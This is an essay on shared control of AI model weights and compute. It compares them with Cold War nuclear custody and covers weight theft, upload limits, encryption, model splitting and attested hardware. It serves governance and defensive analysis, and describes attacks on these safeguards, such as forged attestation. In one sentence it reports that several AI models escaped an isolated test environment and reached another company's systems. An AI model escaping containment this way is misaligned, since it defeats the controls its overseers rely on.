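No Canadian crew could fire a Genie that was in an American-guarded locker at Comox, so guarding the locker was enough to control the rocket. Weights are usually in several places at once, so a thief who finds one copy well guarded can look for another. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, lists five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, the service it sells to customers, and installations run by other organisations on their own premises. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, but expects this to become rarer.

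A thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, so no file goes missing the way a stolen Genie would have. SecurityWeek notes that skilled intruders can break in and copy the weights without altering the file, so the owner may never know. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they know of by well-resourced states never become public.

Taking weights back is even harder. A host state could wipe its disks in front of inspectors, but no inspection could rule out a copy on some other disk. RAND knows of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that leaked and could not be recalled, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. Both leaks reportedly came through outsiders to whom the companies had given early access. A host state would also be an outsider with access.

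Finally, a Genie could be fired only once, so releasing two rockets allowed at most two explosions. But a host that receives model weights for one purpose can use them for any other, as often as it likes. Besides the weights, RAND lists only compute and the model's architecture, the general form of the network, as things a thief would need. It estimated that the compute would cost less than half a US cent for roughly 750 words of output, and the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

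Two-key control works when each party can hold back something the other needs, as the United States could with the rocket and Canada with the aircraft. A host state that has chips and a readable copy of the weights (one that is unencrypted or comes with the means to decrypt it) needs nothing more from the developer. The developer can still refuse its consent, but the refusal no longer stops the host from using the weights. Demanding the weights back wouldn't restore the developer's control, because it has no way to check that the host has given up every copy and would have to rely on the host's good faith.

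The Americans also lost their veto once they released a loaded Voodoo, but that release covered two rockets and one flight. The other rockets stayed in their lockers or under guard on the ground. Releasing readable weights is more like handing over the whole stockpile and a factory that makes more rockets at almost no cost.

The host's own veto fares no better. It can refuse to run the model, but the developer will have other copies in other countries.

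Unlike a rocket, a model can also act on its own. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, in July 2026, several OpenAI models got out of a test environment the company believed was isolated and reached another company's systems.

### How quickly a copy can leave

A short calculation gives a sense of the speed. Assume, for illustration, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Kimi K3, and one byte of storage for each. The file is then 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits. A line that carries 10 gigabits per second, ten billion bits, would need

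22.4 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 2,240 seconds,

or about 37 minutes. This assumes that the thief has the whole line and loses no time to errors.

The real file is smaller because Moonshot stores most of the weights in about half a byte each. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its size as 1.56 terabytes. The file would fit on a portable drive, and the same line would transfer it in 21 minutes.

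Still, terabytes are a lot of data compared with most things that spies steal, such as emails or source code. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes using this size as a defence. The operator would physically limit how much data can leave the servers each day. Customers would still get their answers, which are mostly text and take up very little space, but even a thief who controls the servers would have to take the weights out slowly.

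The limit can't be lower than the amount of text that customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size, so a limit alone would delay a thief by only a day. A commenter under the post reasonably objected that the company would surely notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours. To stay hidden, a thief might take only 1 per cent of the allowance, and would then need 100 days. Compressing the text before it leaves would allow a tighter limit and a longer delay.

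Rinberg reports that Anthropic has adopted upload limits. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 argued heatedly about them. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and inconvenience legitimate users little, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. For shared custody, though, much depends on who controls the building, because an upload limit restricts only data sent over the network. It doesn't stop people with keys to the server room from removing the disks.

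### Five sites over five years

Sharing custody means having more places to guard. Suppose that five sites each hold a readable copy, and that each site has a 2 per cent chance of losing a copy in any one year, independently of the other sites and of earlier years. These numbers are invented. The chance that one site gets through one year safely is 0.98. For all five to get through five years, this has to happen 25 times, so the chance of at least one loss is

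1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40,

or about 40 per cent. A single site over the same five years would have a risk of about 10 per cent.

The result is probably too high because it assumes the sites are independent. Sites that run the same software share its flaws, so losses would tend to happen together. At the extreme, if an attack succeeded either at all five sites or at none, the total risk would be 10 per cent, the same as for one site.

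But attackers also look for the weakest site. If four sites were perfectly secure and the fifth had a yearly risk of 10 per cent, the total risk over five years would still be 41 per cent. A careful host state therefore gains little from its own precautions if another host is careless.

A thief who emptied the storage site at Chatham could have taken at most 28 Genies, and the rockets at Bagotville would have been no easier to steal. When several sites hold the same model weights, a thief who copies them from one site has everything stored at the others, so each added site is another place where all of it can be stolen.

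### Keeping thieves out

The lowest risk a site can achieve depends on who is trying to get in. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, compiled 38 methods of attack and defined five security levels, each of which should stop a more capable kind of attacker. It describes the levels as a guide for developers, not a required standard. The table shows a small selection of the measures, and each level also includes the measures of the lower levels.

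| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, with a check on the number of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal staff | Software that lets people use the weights but makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Limits, built into hardware, on how fast data can leave |
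| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, behind eight independent layers of security |

Some of these measures resemble the custodial detachments' procedures. SL3, for instance, requires more than one person to approve sensitive access to the weights, much like the two-man rule for warheads.

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed more as the levels rose. Some believed the measures in SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top intelligence service that had made the theft a priority. They also disagreed about whether a developer should limit access to a few dozen people or fewer.

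Engineers have since begun to work on the top level, SL5. According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that AI companies could adopt, and the Intelligence Security Lab is developing highly secure computer clusters.

Better security only partly protects weights from the state that hosts them. RAND mostly considered foreign governments that steal in secret, but it warns that developers will find their weights much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use the power of the state on their own soil, and its list of attacks includes armed break-ins and military takeover. A host government can send police officers or technicians into a data centre on its territory, and may be able to do so legally.

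Canada could also have overpowered the Americans at Comox, but it would have gained only a few dozen rockets, and Washington would have known within hours. A host state that secretly copied a model might never face consequences.

### The same abilities without the file

Even if a developer and its home state kept perfect custody of a model's weights, they would not fully control its abilities, because others can get similar abilities without the weights.

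Two-key control of a model's weights does not prevent distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. RAND lists distillation among its methods of attack. It requires only the access a paying customer has, so an ally allowed to use a model can also collect the answers needed to train an imitation. RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) requires developers to limit the number of questions from each account, but a determined copier can open more accounts.

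A distilled model is usually worse than the original. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi called the model "somewhat distilled" and thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model did so poorly at exploiting software flaws. This explanation is a conjecture, but it would make sense if the American models' filters had blocked the most dangerous answers, leaving a copier nothing to learn from.

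Rivals can also discover the necessary methods for themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer that starts two years after the leader needs about an eighth of the compute the leader used to reach the same performance.

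Some of the ideas behind this progress are short enough that a researcher could reveal them in conversation, whereas an employee couldn't recite three trillion weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that some discoveries keep their value for years and others for only weeks, partly because someone else may make the same discovery independently.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained models that rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute. It reported that the final training run of one model cost 5.6 million dollars, but that figure left out earlier research, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over 500 million dollars. Catching up therefore cost much less than leading, but still more than most countries that might host someone else's model could afford.

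### How far behind are the models that anyone can download?

The easiest way to get a capable model without permission is to download an open-weight one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) says that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The US government has no veto over the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open-weight models. It debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

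*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports British and American tests from July 2026 that compared Kimi K3 with closed models and with GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model for attacking software. On ExploitBench, a test on browser flaws that gives partial credit for progress towards a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Another test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step route through it that would take a human expert around 20 hours to complete. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5.

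Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Real companies would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders and no penalty for tripping alarms, and had been built with a possible attack path. The testers' overall estimate of Kimi K3's ability is less certain than their estimates for the other models because they based it on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

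Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured the gap in time. It found that GLM-5.2 and another recent open-weight model performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI warns that these results do not show whether open models will soon match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Kimi K3 did not produce a single full exploit, which suggests that the caution was justified. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

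The gap in general ability is smaller for the best open models. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that, as of 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

These figures put a rough limit on what joint control of a single model can achieve. If a developer and two governments share the keys to the world's best model, they control something nobody else has for perhaps three to seven months, or somewhat longer for the most dangerous skills. After that, a country they refuse can download a comparable model. For this reason, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a leading developer keep open-weight models in reserve.

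Two-key control might be worth having even if it lasted only a few months. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar tools without safeguards.

### What a copier still lacks

Anyone who copies a large model still has to run it. Moonshot recommends 64 or more specialised chips for Kimi K3, according to SemiAnalysis. Few criminals have that many, and serving a whole country would take far more. But the model can run on fewer. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide for software that runs models, includes a configuration for two Nvidia H200 servers, which usually hold eight chips each, for a total of 16.

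The need for chips is therefore a real obstacle for a small group of thieves but hardly one for a government. It is weakest for a host state that agrees to house a frontier model, the most important case here, because that state already has the chips in the same building. Khawam thinks export controls at the right chokepoints can still reduce the risks of published weights, and the chip supply is an obvious candidate.

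Models also go out of date much faster than rockets. If open-weight models catch up in six months, five sites have to keep their copies safe for only that long. On the same invented assumptions, the chance of a loss in that time is 1 − 0.98^2.5, or about 5 per cent instead of 40.

As a model ages, the developer also regains some bargaining power. A host that secretly kept a copy would have one model that was falling behind, and the developer could refuse to supply newer ones. Canada wanted the same rocket for nineteen years, whereas a host state will probably want a new model every few months. The threat of losing access works only if the developer discovers the breach and the host expects to need the developer again.

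Ageing reduces a copied model's competitive value more than its capacity for harm. A year-old model competes poorly with the latest one, but it can still find unpatched flaws in a hospital's computers.

People have also copied nuclear secrets, so weights might not be such a special case. Soviet spies obtained information from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first American nuclear bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument from this case that even with security like that at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, the key ideas in AI would leak at a similar rate and rivals would stay close behind.

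Bomb designs are more like the methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want to protect than like weights. A stolen design saved a government years of research, but the government still had to produce plutonium and build the bomb. Someone who steals weights gets the finished product and can use it the same day. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who otherwise compare chips with uranium, found no direct nuclear parallel for the release of a trained model's weights.

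### Are nuclear comparisons any use?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the comparison can point to several differences. AI is a general-purpose technology that people use throughout the economy, rather than a narrow class of weapon. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear research from early on. Software also changes faster than weapons do and is harder to detect. Experts still disagree about the dangers of AI, but nobody doubted what the bomb could do after Hiroshima.

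Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the critics misunderstand how scholars use the comparison. Few scholars want to copy a nuclear institution exactly. They use nuclear history as a source of precise terms for describing rivalry and deterrence, as a record of policies that failed, and as evidence that governments once seriously discussed proposals as radical as international control of all dangerous nuclear activity. A nuclear policy that would not work for AI can also be informative if it is clear why it would fail. The Genie comparison is informative in this way because the fences and guards that could control the rocket can't control a file.

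In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under international control. According to one account that Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Allies may be similarly suspicious of a home state that offers them a key to a model but never the means to build one.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is more hopeful. Baker found that the strongest inspection systems in nuclear arms control have had no known major failures. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, checking that countries obey rules on large-scale AI training would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed.

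That conclusion concerns training runs on thousands of specialised chips, and it does not carry over to copies of weights. According to Baker's history, an earlier inspection system concentrated on the nuclear facilities that countries had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. This suggests that inspectors would have little chance of finding an undeclared hard drive, which is much easier to hide than a building full of nuclear equipment.

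Hatz also repeats other scholars' caution against drawing conclusions from a single historical case. The Genie offers especially little evidence because no Canadian crew ever had to fire it, so nobody knows how well the two governments' controls would have worked in a war.

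## Can encryption or secure hardware give a model two keys?

A host state that has chips and readable weights can run a model without its developer. An encrypted copy is useless without a key, which the developer can withhold. The difficulty comes when the host uses the model, because a chip ordinarily needs the decrypted weights to calculate an answer, and the chip is in the host's building.

Engineers have tried four ways to give a model two keys: splitting the key, splitting the model, running the model without decrypting its weights, and decrypting the weights only inside a chip that its owner can't look into. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists shared governance of a model among the field's open problems and warns that many of the tools it discusses are hypothetical.

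### Dividing the key

Encryption scrambles a file using a key, a long secret number, and anyone with the key can unscramble it. Two parties could each keep half the digits, but then each would know half of the key. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979, avoids this by hiding the key in a line on a graph.

A small example uses arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Suppose the key is 7. A computer picks a random slope, here 5, and forms the line f(x) = 7 + 5x, whose value at x = 0 is the key. The developer receives the value at x = 1 and the host state the value at x = 2:

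f(1) = 12 ≡ 1

f(2) = 17 ≡ 6

The sign ≡ means "has the same remainder as". A line rises by the same amount at every step, so the two parties can work back from their values to the one at x = 0:

f(0) = 2·f(1) − f(2) = 2·1 − 6 = −4 ≡ 7

On its own, the developer knows only that f(1) = 1. All eleven possible keys fit that value, each with a different slope. A key of 0 fits with a slope of 1, a key of 1 with a slope of 0, and a key of 2 with a slope of 10. The developer's share therefore gives it no information about the key, however powerful its computers. A real system would replace 11 with a prime number about 78 digits long.

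The home state could also have a share, which on the same line would be f(3) = 22 ≡ 0. Any two of the three parties could then recover the key, so the developer and the home state could do so without the host. To give each party a veto, the computer has to use a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine.

Requiring all three parties makes it more likely that nobody can use the model when it is needed. If each party had a 90 per cent chance of answering in time, independently of the others, at least two would answer 97 per cent of the time, but all three only 73 per cent. The governments would have to choose between giving each of them a veto and having a system that still works when one of them can't be reached.

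Secret sharing has almost no effect on speed, because the parties need to recover the key only when a server loads the model. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that one processor core could handle nearly 14 gigabytes a second with a standard encryption method. At that rate, it could decrypt a file the size of Kimi K3's weights in about two minutes. *CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes a file format for distributing encrypted weights.

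The protection ends once the server has put readable weights in its memory, because a host state that controls the building can try to copy them from there. The host could also leave the server running for months on a single approval. A permissive action link also stops protecting a weapon once it is unlocked, but the weapon can explode only once.

Key sharing is still useful for weights on a disk, in transit or in a server that is switched off. It would prevent a thief who stole the disks from reading the weights, and the host from starting the model without permission. The host's share gives it a weaker veto, because the developer has readable copies at home.

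### Dividing the model

In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed dividing the weights themselves, so that every party would have to consent each time the model ran or learned.

A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, calculates a new list and passes it on. In the team's example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs her layer and sends the results to Bob, who finishes the calculation. During training, Bob also measures the error and sends back the information Alice needs to adjust her weights. Neither has to show the other any weights, and either can stop the model by not running their part of it.

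Splitting the model adds little computing, because the calculations are the same as usual, but it does add delay. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If the developer kept some layers at home, the signal would have to cross between the countries and back for every token. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, assume that a round trip over a long-distance network takes 70 milliseconds. At that speed, a single reply could come no faster than about 14 tokens a second, which is quicker than most people read but slow for an agent writing a large program.

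The "missing part" plan of Diefenbaker's ministers was similar, but it depended on aircraft bringing the part north in time. A model's missing layers never have to move, since only their results cross the border, and the developer can withdraw its consent in the middle of a conversation.

But a missing part gives its holder a veto only if the other side can't make a replacement. Martic and colleagues tested this by training networks, erasing one layer and measuring how much training it took to repair the damage. They expressed the difficulty as a ratio:

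difficulty = cost of retraining the incomplete model ÷ cost of the original training

Both figures are for reaching the same level of performance. A result of 1 would mean that the thief saves nothing compared with training from scratch. For two image-recognition networks, restoring full performance took about 40 per cent of the original training, and restoring most of it often took much less. The missing layer's type and position mattered, but its number of weights made little difference. Game-playing systems were harder to repair, partly because a damaged system could no longer produce good games to learn from.

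Having to spend forty per cent of the cost of a frontier model would put off many host states. But that figure is only an upper limit, because a better retraining method might cost less. The experiments also used networks tiny by today's standards, and they left out the results the missing layers send back, which a real host would have.

Those results can reveal the layers' weights. If a layer had a single weight and turned 3 into 12, anyone who saw both numbers would know that the weight was 4. For a layer that multiplies a list of 8,000 numbers by a table of weights, working out the table takes about 8,000 different examples. Each token supplies one, so a few dozen pages of text might be enough. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) warns of this weakness in a system where the customer sees the values between short stretches of the network. The customer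 could recover each stretch's weights by ordinary regression, a standard method of fitting numbers to data.

The developer could make this harder by keeping a long run of consecutive layers, so that the host sees only the input to the first and the output of the last. But the more layers the developer keeps, the more of the computing it has to do. At the extreme, it runs the whole model itself and the host is an ordinary customer.

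Splitting a finished model also gives the host no real veto, because the developer already has every layer. Martic and colleagues' scheme avoids this problem only when the parties train the model together and each keeps its own layers from the start. Two countries that wanted equal control would have to agree on the split before training, when neither knew how good the model would be.

### Calculating on hidden numbers

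Secure multi-party computation goes further and divides every individual weight. Take a weight of 7 and an input of 5, again modulo 11. A computer splits 7 at random into 3 and 4, and splits 5 into 9 and 7, since 9 + 7 = 16 ≡ 5. The developer gets 3 and 9, and the host gets 4 and 7. To add the weight and the input, each party adds its own two numbers:

developer: 3 + 9 = 12 ≡ 1

host: 4 + 7 = 11 ≡ 0

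Together they have 1 + 0 = 1, which is correct because 7 + 5 = 12 ≡ 1. Neither party learned the weight or the input.

Multiplication is harder:

(3 + 4) × (9 + 7) = 3×9 + 3×7 + 4×9 + 4×7

The developer can work out 3×9 and the host 4×7, but each of the middle terms needs one number from each side. To compute those, the parties have to exchange messages disguised with random numbers that someone prepared in advance. A language model performs billions of multiplications for each token, as well as even more awkward operations such as comparisons. Huang and colleagues identify this communication as the main bottleneck.

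In principle this is the best two-key system of the four. The weights stay divided even while the model runs, and either party can stop the model by switching off its own computer. A host that opened its server would find only random-looking numbers. These methods fail if the parties secretly pool their shares, which worries companies that use them to protect customers. Such pooling matters less for shared custody, because a developer and a host that pool their shares have both consented.

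Homomorphic encryption needs much less communication. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer without decrypting them. A host could run the whole model on its own machines and still need a key to read each answer. Martic and colleagues noted that several parties could share this key to keep control over how the model is used.

A developer whose model runs in another country needs the weights encrypted. Most current systems instead hide the customer's question from the company running the server, while the server holds the weights in readable form. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built an open-source system of this kind called Themis, state that they do not protect the weights. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) treats encrypting the weights and encrypting the question as separate choices.

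Once encrypted weights have been applied to a question, the results are encrypted too, so the later layers have to multiply one encrypted number by another. According to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026), this takes substantially more computing than multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one.

Even without that overhead, the systems are slow. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up homomorphic encryption by spreading the work over several chips. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) focuses on generating text rather than reading it. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses two-party computation and can hide the weights, although by default it treats them as public. The table gives results from all four teams for versions of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights, a small model by current standards.

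| Team | Method | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Read 128 tokens on one Nvidia H100 chip | 366 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Read 128 tokens on one H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Read 128 tokens on eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Write one token | Under 100 seconds |
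| Ma and colleagues | Two-party computation | Process 64 tokens, one chip for each party | 10.6 seconds |

At 100 seconds a token, a reply of 200 tokens would take about five and a half hours.

At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 16 gigabytes. The type of chip Ma and colleagues used can read 1.6 terabytes a second from memory, so it can read all the weights in about 10 milliseconds. An unprotected model needs roughly that long to process a short text or write one token. By this rough estimate, two-party computation is about 1,000 times slower than normal, and homomorphic text generation is up to 10,000 times slower. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports a slowdown of 50 to 200 times for much smaller networks, before counting network delay.

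The figure of 10.6 seconds also doesn't reflect the key material consumed or the delay between distant sites. Each run used 160 gigabytes of random key material that can't safely be reused, so a thousand such requests would consume 160 terabytes. Both chips were in the same laboratory. For a much smaller model, Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds in the laboratory and projected 9.9 seconds over a link with a 4-millisecond delay, which is far shorter than the delay between Washington and Abu Dhabi would be.

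These methods are improving quickly. The first multi-party system to run a model with seven billion weights took about five minutes per token, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). But Kimi K3 has 350 times as many weights as the Llama model in the table. For now, hidden calculation might be suitable for asking a small model a rare, important question, but it can't support a national AI service.

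The security proofs also tend to assume that both parties follow the rules and only try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. A host state that wanted the weights might send false messages instead. Ma and colleagues leave stronger protection against cheating to future work.

Hiding the questions also creates a problem for the developer's veto, because a developer that can't read requests can't tell a hospital's question from an attacker's. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private computation may hinder efforts to prevent abuse. They suggest checking who uses the system, limiting how often they use it, and inspecting answers at the point where someone is entitled to read them. A developer that relied on the first two measures would be giving a form of advance authorisation for particular users and quantities.

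### Chips that decrypt only after both parties agree

Something has to read the weights, and protected chips are meant to ensure that only the chip can. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, describe a version that combines an Intel processor with Nvidia's AI chips. The hardware is designed to keep weights and users' data out of reach of everyone else, including the company that runs the building and the server's administrator.

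Attestation lets people elsewhere check the arrangement. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. Any change to the software, such as making it save the weights to a disk, would change the fingerprint.

Adding secret sharing turns this into a two-key system. The host state starts the machine, and the chip sends its signed report to both parties. Each party compares the fingerprint with that of the version it approved and, if they match, sends its share of the decryption key to the chip over an encrypted connection. The chip combines the shares and decrypts the weights in its protected area. Either party can block decryption by withholding its share, and neither the host's staff nor the developer's handles the complete key.

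The approval can be temporary. The parties could write the software to erase the key every night unless both renew their consent. A developer that changed its mind would then wait at most a day for the key to be erased. An American custodian at Comox could not withdraw approval once a Voodoo had taken off with its rockets.

Protected chips also keep most of their speed. On a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of about 1 to 3 per cent when running models and 10 to 13 per cent when training them. Most of the slowdown in training came from encrypting the traffic between chips. With badly configured software, the slowdown could reach 30 to 40 per cent.

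Those tests used only one machine, and a model as large as Kimi K3 usually needs more. Asad and Grunseid expect protection across several machines to be harder but did not measure it, so the overhead for the largest models could be higher.

Large companies already use hardware of this kind. In 2025 Meta introduced Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google introduced Private AI Compute for requests too demanding for a phone. Both use protected hardware to keep users' data from the company running the servers. Neither gives a government a share of the key, but both show that the technology can work at scale.

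### What could a host do with the machine in its hands?

Asad and Grunseid measured the protection's overhead but did not test its security. A host state is an especially difficult opponent because it has the machine, plenty of time and probably a laboratory. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack on protected servers with Intel and AMD processors that recovered secrets, including keys that sign attestation reports. Both manufacturers regard attacks by someone with physical access as outside the scope of these products' protection.

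Stolen signing keys are worse than a single compromised machine because a thief could use them to sign a report claiming that an ordinary server is a protected one. A developer on another continent might then send its share of the key to that server, which can't keep it secret. The manufacturer can cancel a stolen key once it learns of the theft, but by then the thief may have copied the weights, since one successful attack on one machine can expose the whole model.

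An ordinary bug could also expose the weights. Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program has flaws. If the approved version leaked weights, both parties would still check the fingerprint, find it correct and send their shares.

Guards become useful again here, because they can keep people with tools away from the hardware. The developer could station a small custodial detachment of its staff in the server room, seal the machines and install cameras, which would make a secret attack much harder. The host's police could still remove the staff by force, but the developer would know at once. It could then withhold the next day's key, but it could not be sure the weights already in the chip were safe.

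### Who makes the lock?

Both parties also have to trust the manufacturer. In Asad and Grunseid's machine, the signatures trace back to Intel and Nvidia, which are American companies. A Canadian official would rely on them for evidence about a computer in Canada. If the US government ordered a manufacturer to sign a false report, or to build in a way to disable the chips, Canada might not be able to find out. An American developer would have the same worry about chips designed in the host state.

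States have faced this difficulty with nuclear safety equipment. In a 2024 study, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined American attempts to share such technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary, success depended on how complex the technology was and how far the two sides trusted each other. Sharing the more complex devices required close technical cooperation, which risked exposing each side's sensitive information. Ding draws lessons from this for proposals to build "Permissive Action Links for AI".

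The recipient also has reason to be careful, because whoever designs a lock may know how to open or jam it. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials suspected American technology for securing their warheads might contain a hidden switch to disable the weapons.

Ding's reasoning suggests that governments wary of each other should find secret sharing an easy technique to share. The method takes a page to explain, and each side can write its own program and check the results by hand. A protected chip would be much harder to share because it has billions of parts and a confidential design. The manufacturer could reassure a foreign government only by letting that government's engineers study the design closely. Those engineers might learn how to break into the chip, so an inspection thorough enough to satisfy the host could alarm the developer.

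Using equipment from two manufacturers helps a little. The host could build its own device to store its share of the key, and would then know exactly how the device worked and when it had been used to give consent. But the host would still have to send that share into an American chip.

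## Is joint control of computing power closer to the Genie?

Chips are much easier to keep in custody than a file of weights. A guard can count the chips in a building and see an empty slot if one is stolen, and nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a file. Making more takes equipment that very few companies have. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, only three firms make the fast memory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors.

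Large numbers of running chips are also hard to move or hide. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 10 megawatts of power, so 100,000 need about 100 megawatts, plus cooling equipment. Custody of a hall of chips is therefore much like custody of a row of Genie lockers.

A Genie had only one use, whereas a chip can do any calculation. A guard in a data centre sees the same racks whether the chips are modelling the weather or training a cyber weapon. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware, Ansari (2026) reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who is disguising the work. Guards can keep the chips in the building, but joint control also requires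 a say over what the chips run.

### What each side can withhold

Suppose a host state has a data centre full of American chips. The supplier is the chipmaker together with the government that licenses the chips' export.

| Party | What it can withhold | When the chips stop |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Electricity | At once |
| Host state | Access to the site, with police if necessary | Within hours or days |
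| Supplier | Repairs and software updates | Gradually, as parts fail |
| Supplier | New chips | They don't stop, but they fall behind |
| Supplier | A licence that each chip needs in order to run | When the current licence expires, if anyone builds such chips |

For now, the host has the faster veto because it can cut power to the whole site from one point, even halfway through a training run. Other countries can also check that the chips are off. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that, as a last resort, rival states could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it, although they would lose all the income from them.

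The host's veto covers only its own territory, however, and a developer with data centres elsewhere can move the work there.

### A start switch that needs several signatures

Sastry and colleagues propose giving several parties control over the "start switch" for large training runs. Each party would have a private key for signing documents, and the chips would store the matching public keys, which can check signatures but can't produce them. The developer would describe the proposed job, and each party would examine and sign the description. The chips would start only if every signature was valid and the job matched the description.

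Unlike a system that splits a decryption key, this one doesn't need to put any party's secret into the chip. A host that opened a chip would find only public keys, so it would have to disable the check to bypass the system.

Joint control of computing power is closer to how the Thor missile was controlled than to the permissive action link that Sastry and colleagues compare it to, because each party would have its own key.

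They also call the proposal speculative and think only extreme risks might justify it. A veto can stop one reckless developer from endangering everyone else, but it might also "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" that holds one. They note that well-meant vetoes in other fields have blocked useful projects, sometimes including those the vetoes were meant to help. A host state could, for example, refuse to sign until it got a trade concession unrelated to safety.

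A government also needs to know something about a training run to decide whether to sign, but the details may be trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it. A developer might use one to prove that a run stays below an agreed size.

### How far the hardware has got

Ansari gives joint cryptographic control of training runs the lowest of four feasibility ratings, "speculative", and states, "No prototype exists." Designers would still have to decide who keeps the keys, who chooses the signatories and what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

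Work on the parts is further along. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip with thousands of small "security blocks", each of which would stop some essential operation unless it had a valid licence. Each block would generate a random number that the next licence had to include, so nobody could reuse an old licence. Ansari puts each block at up to 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up to 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks have enough room for defences against an attacker who measures their power use or disturbs their voltage.

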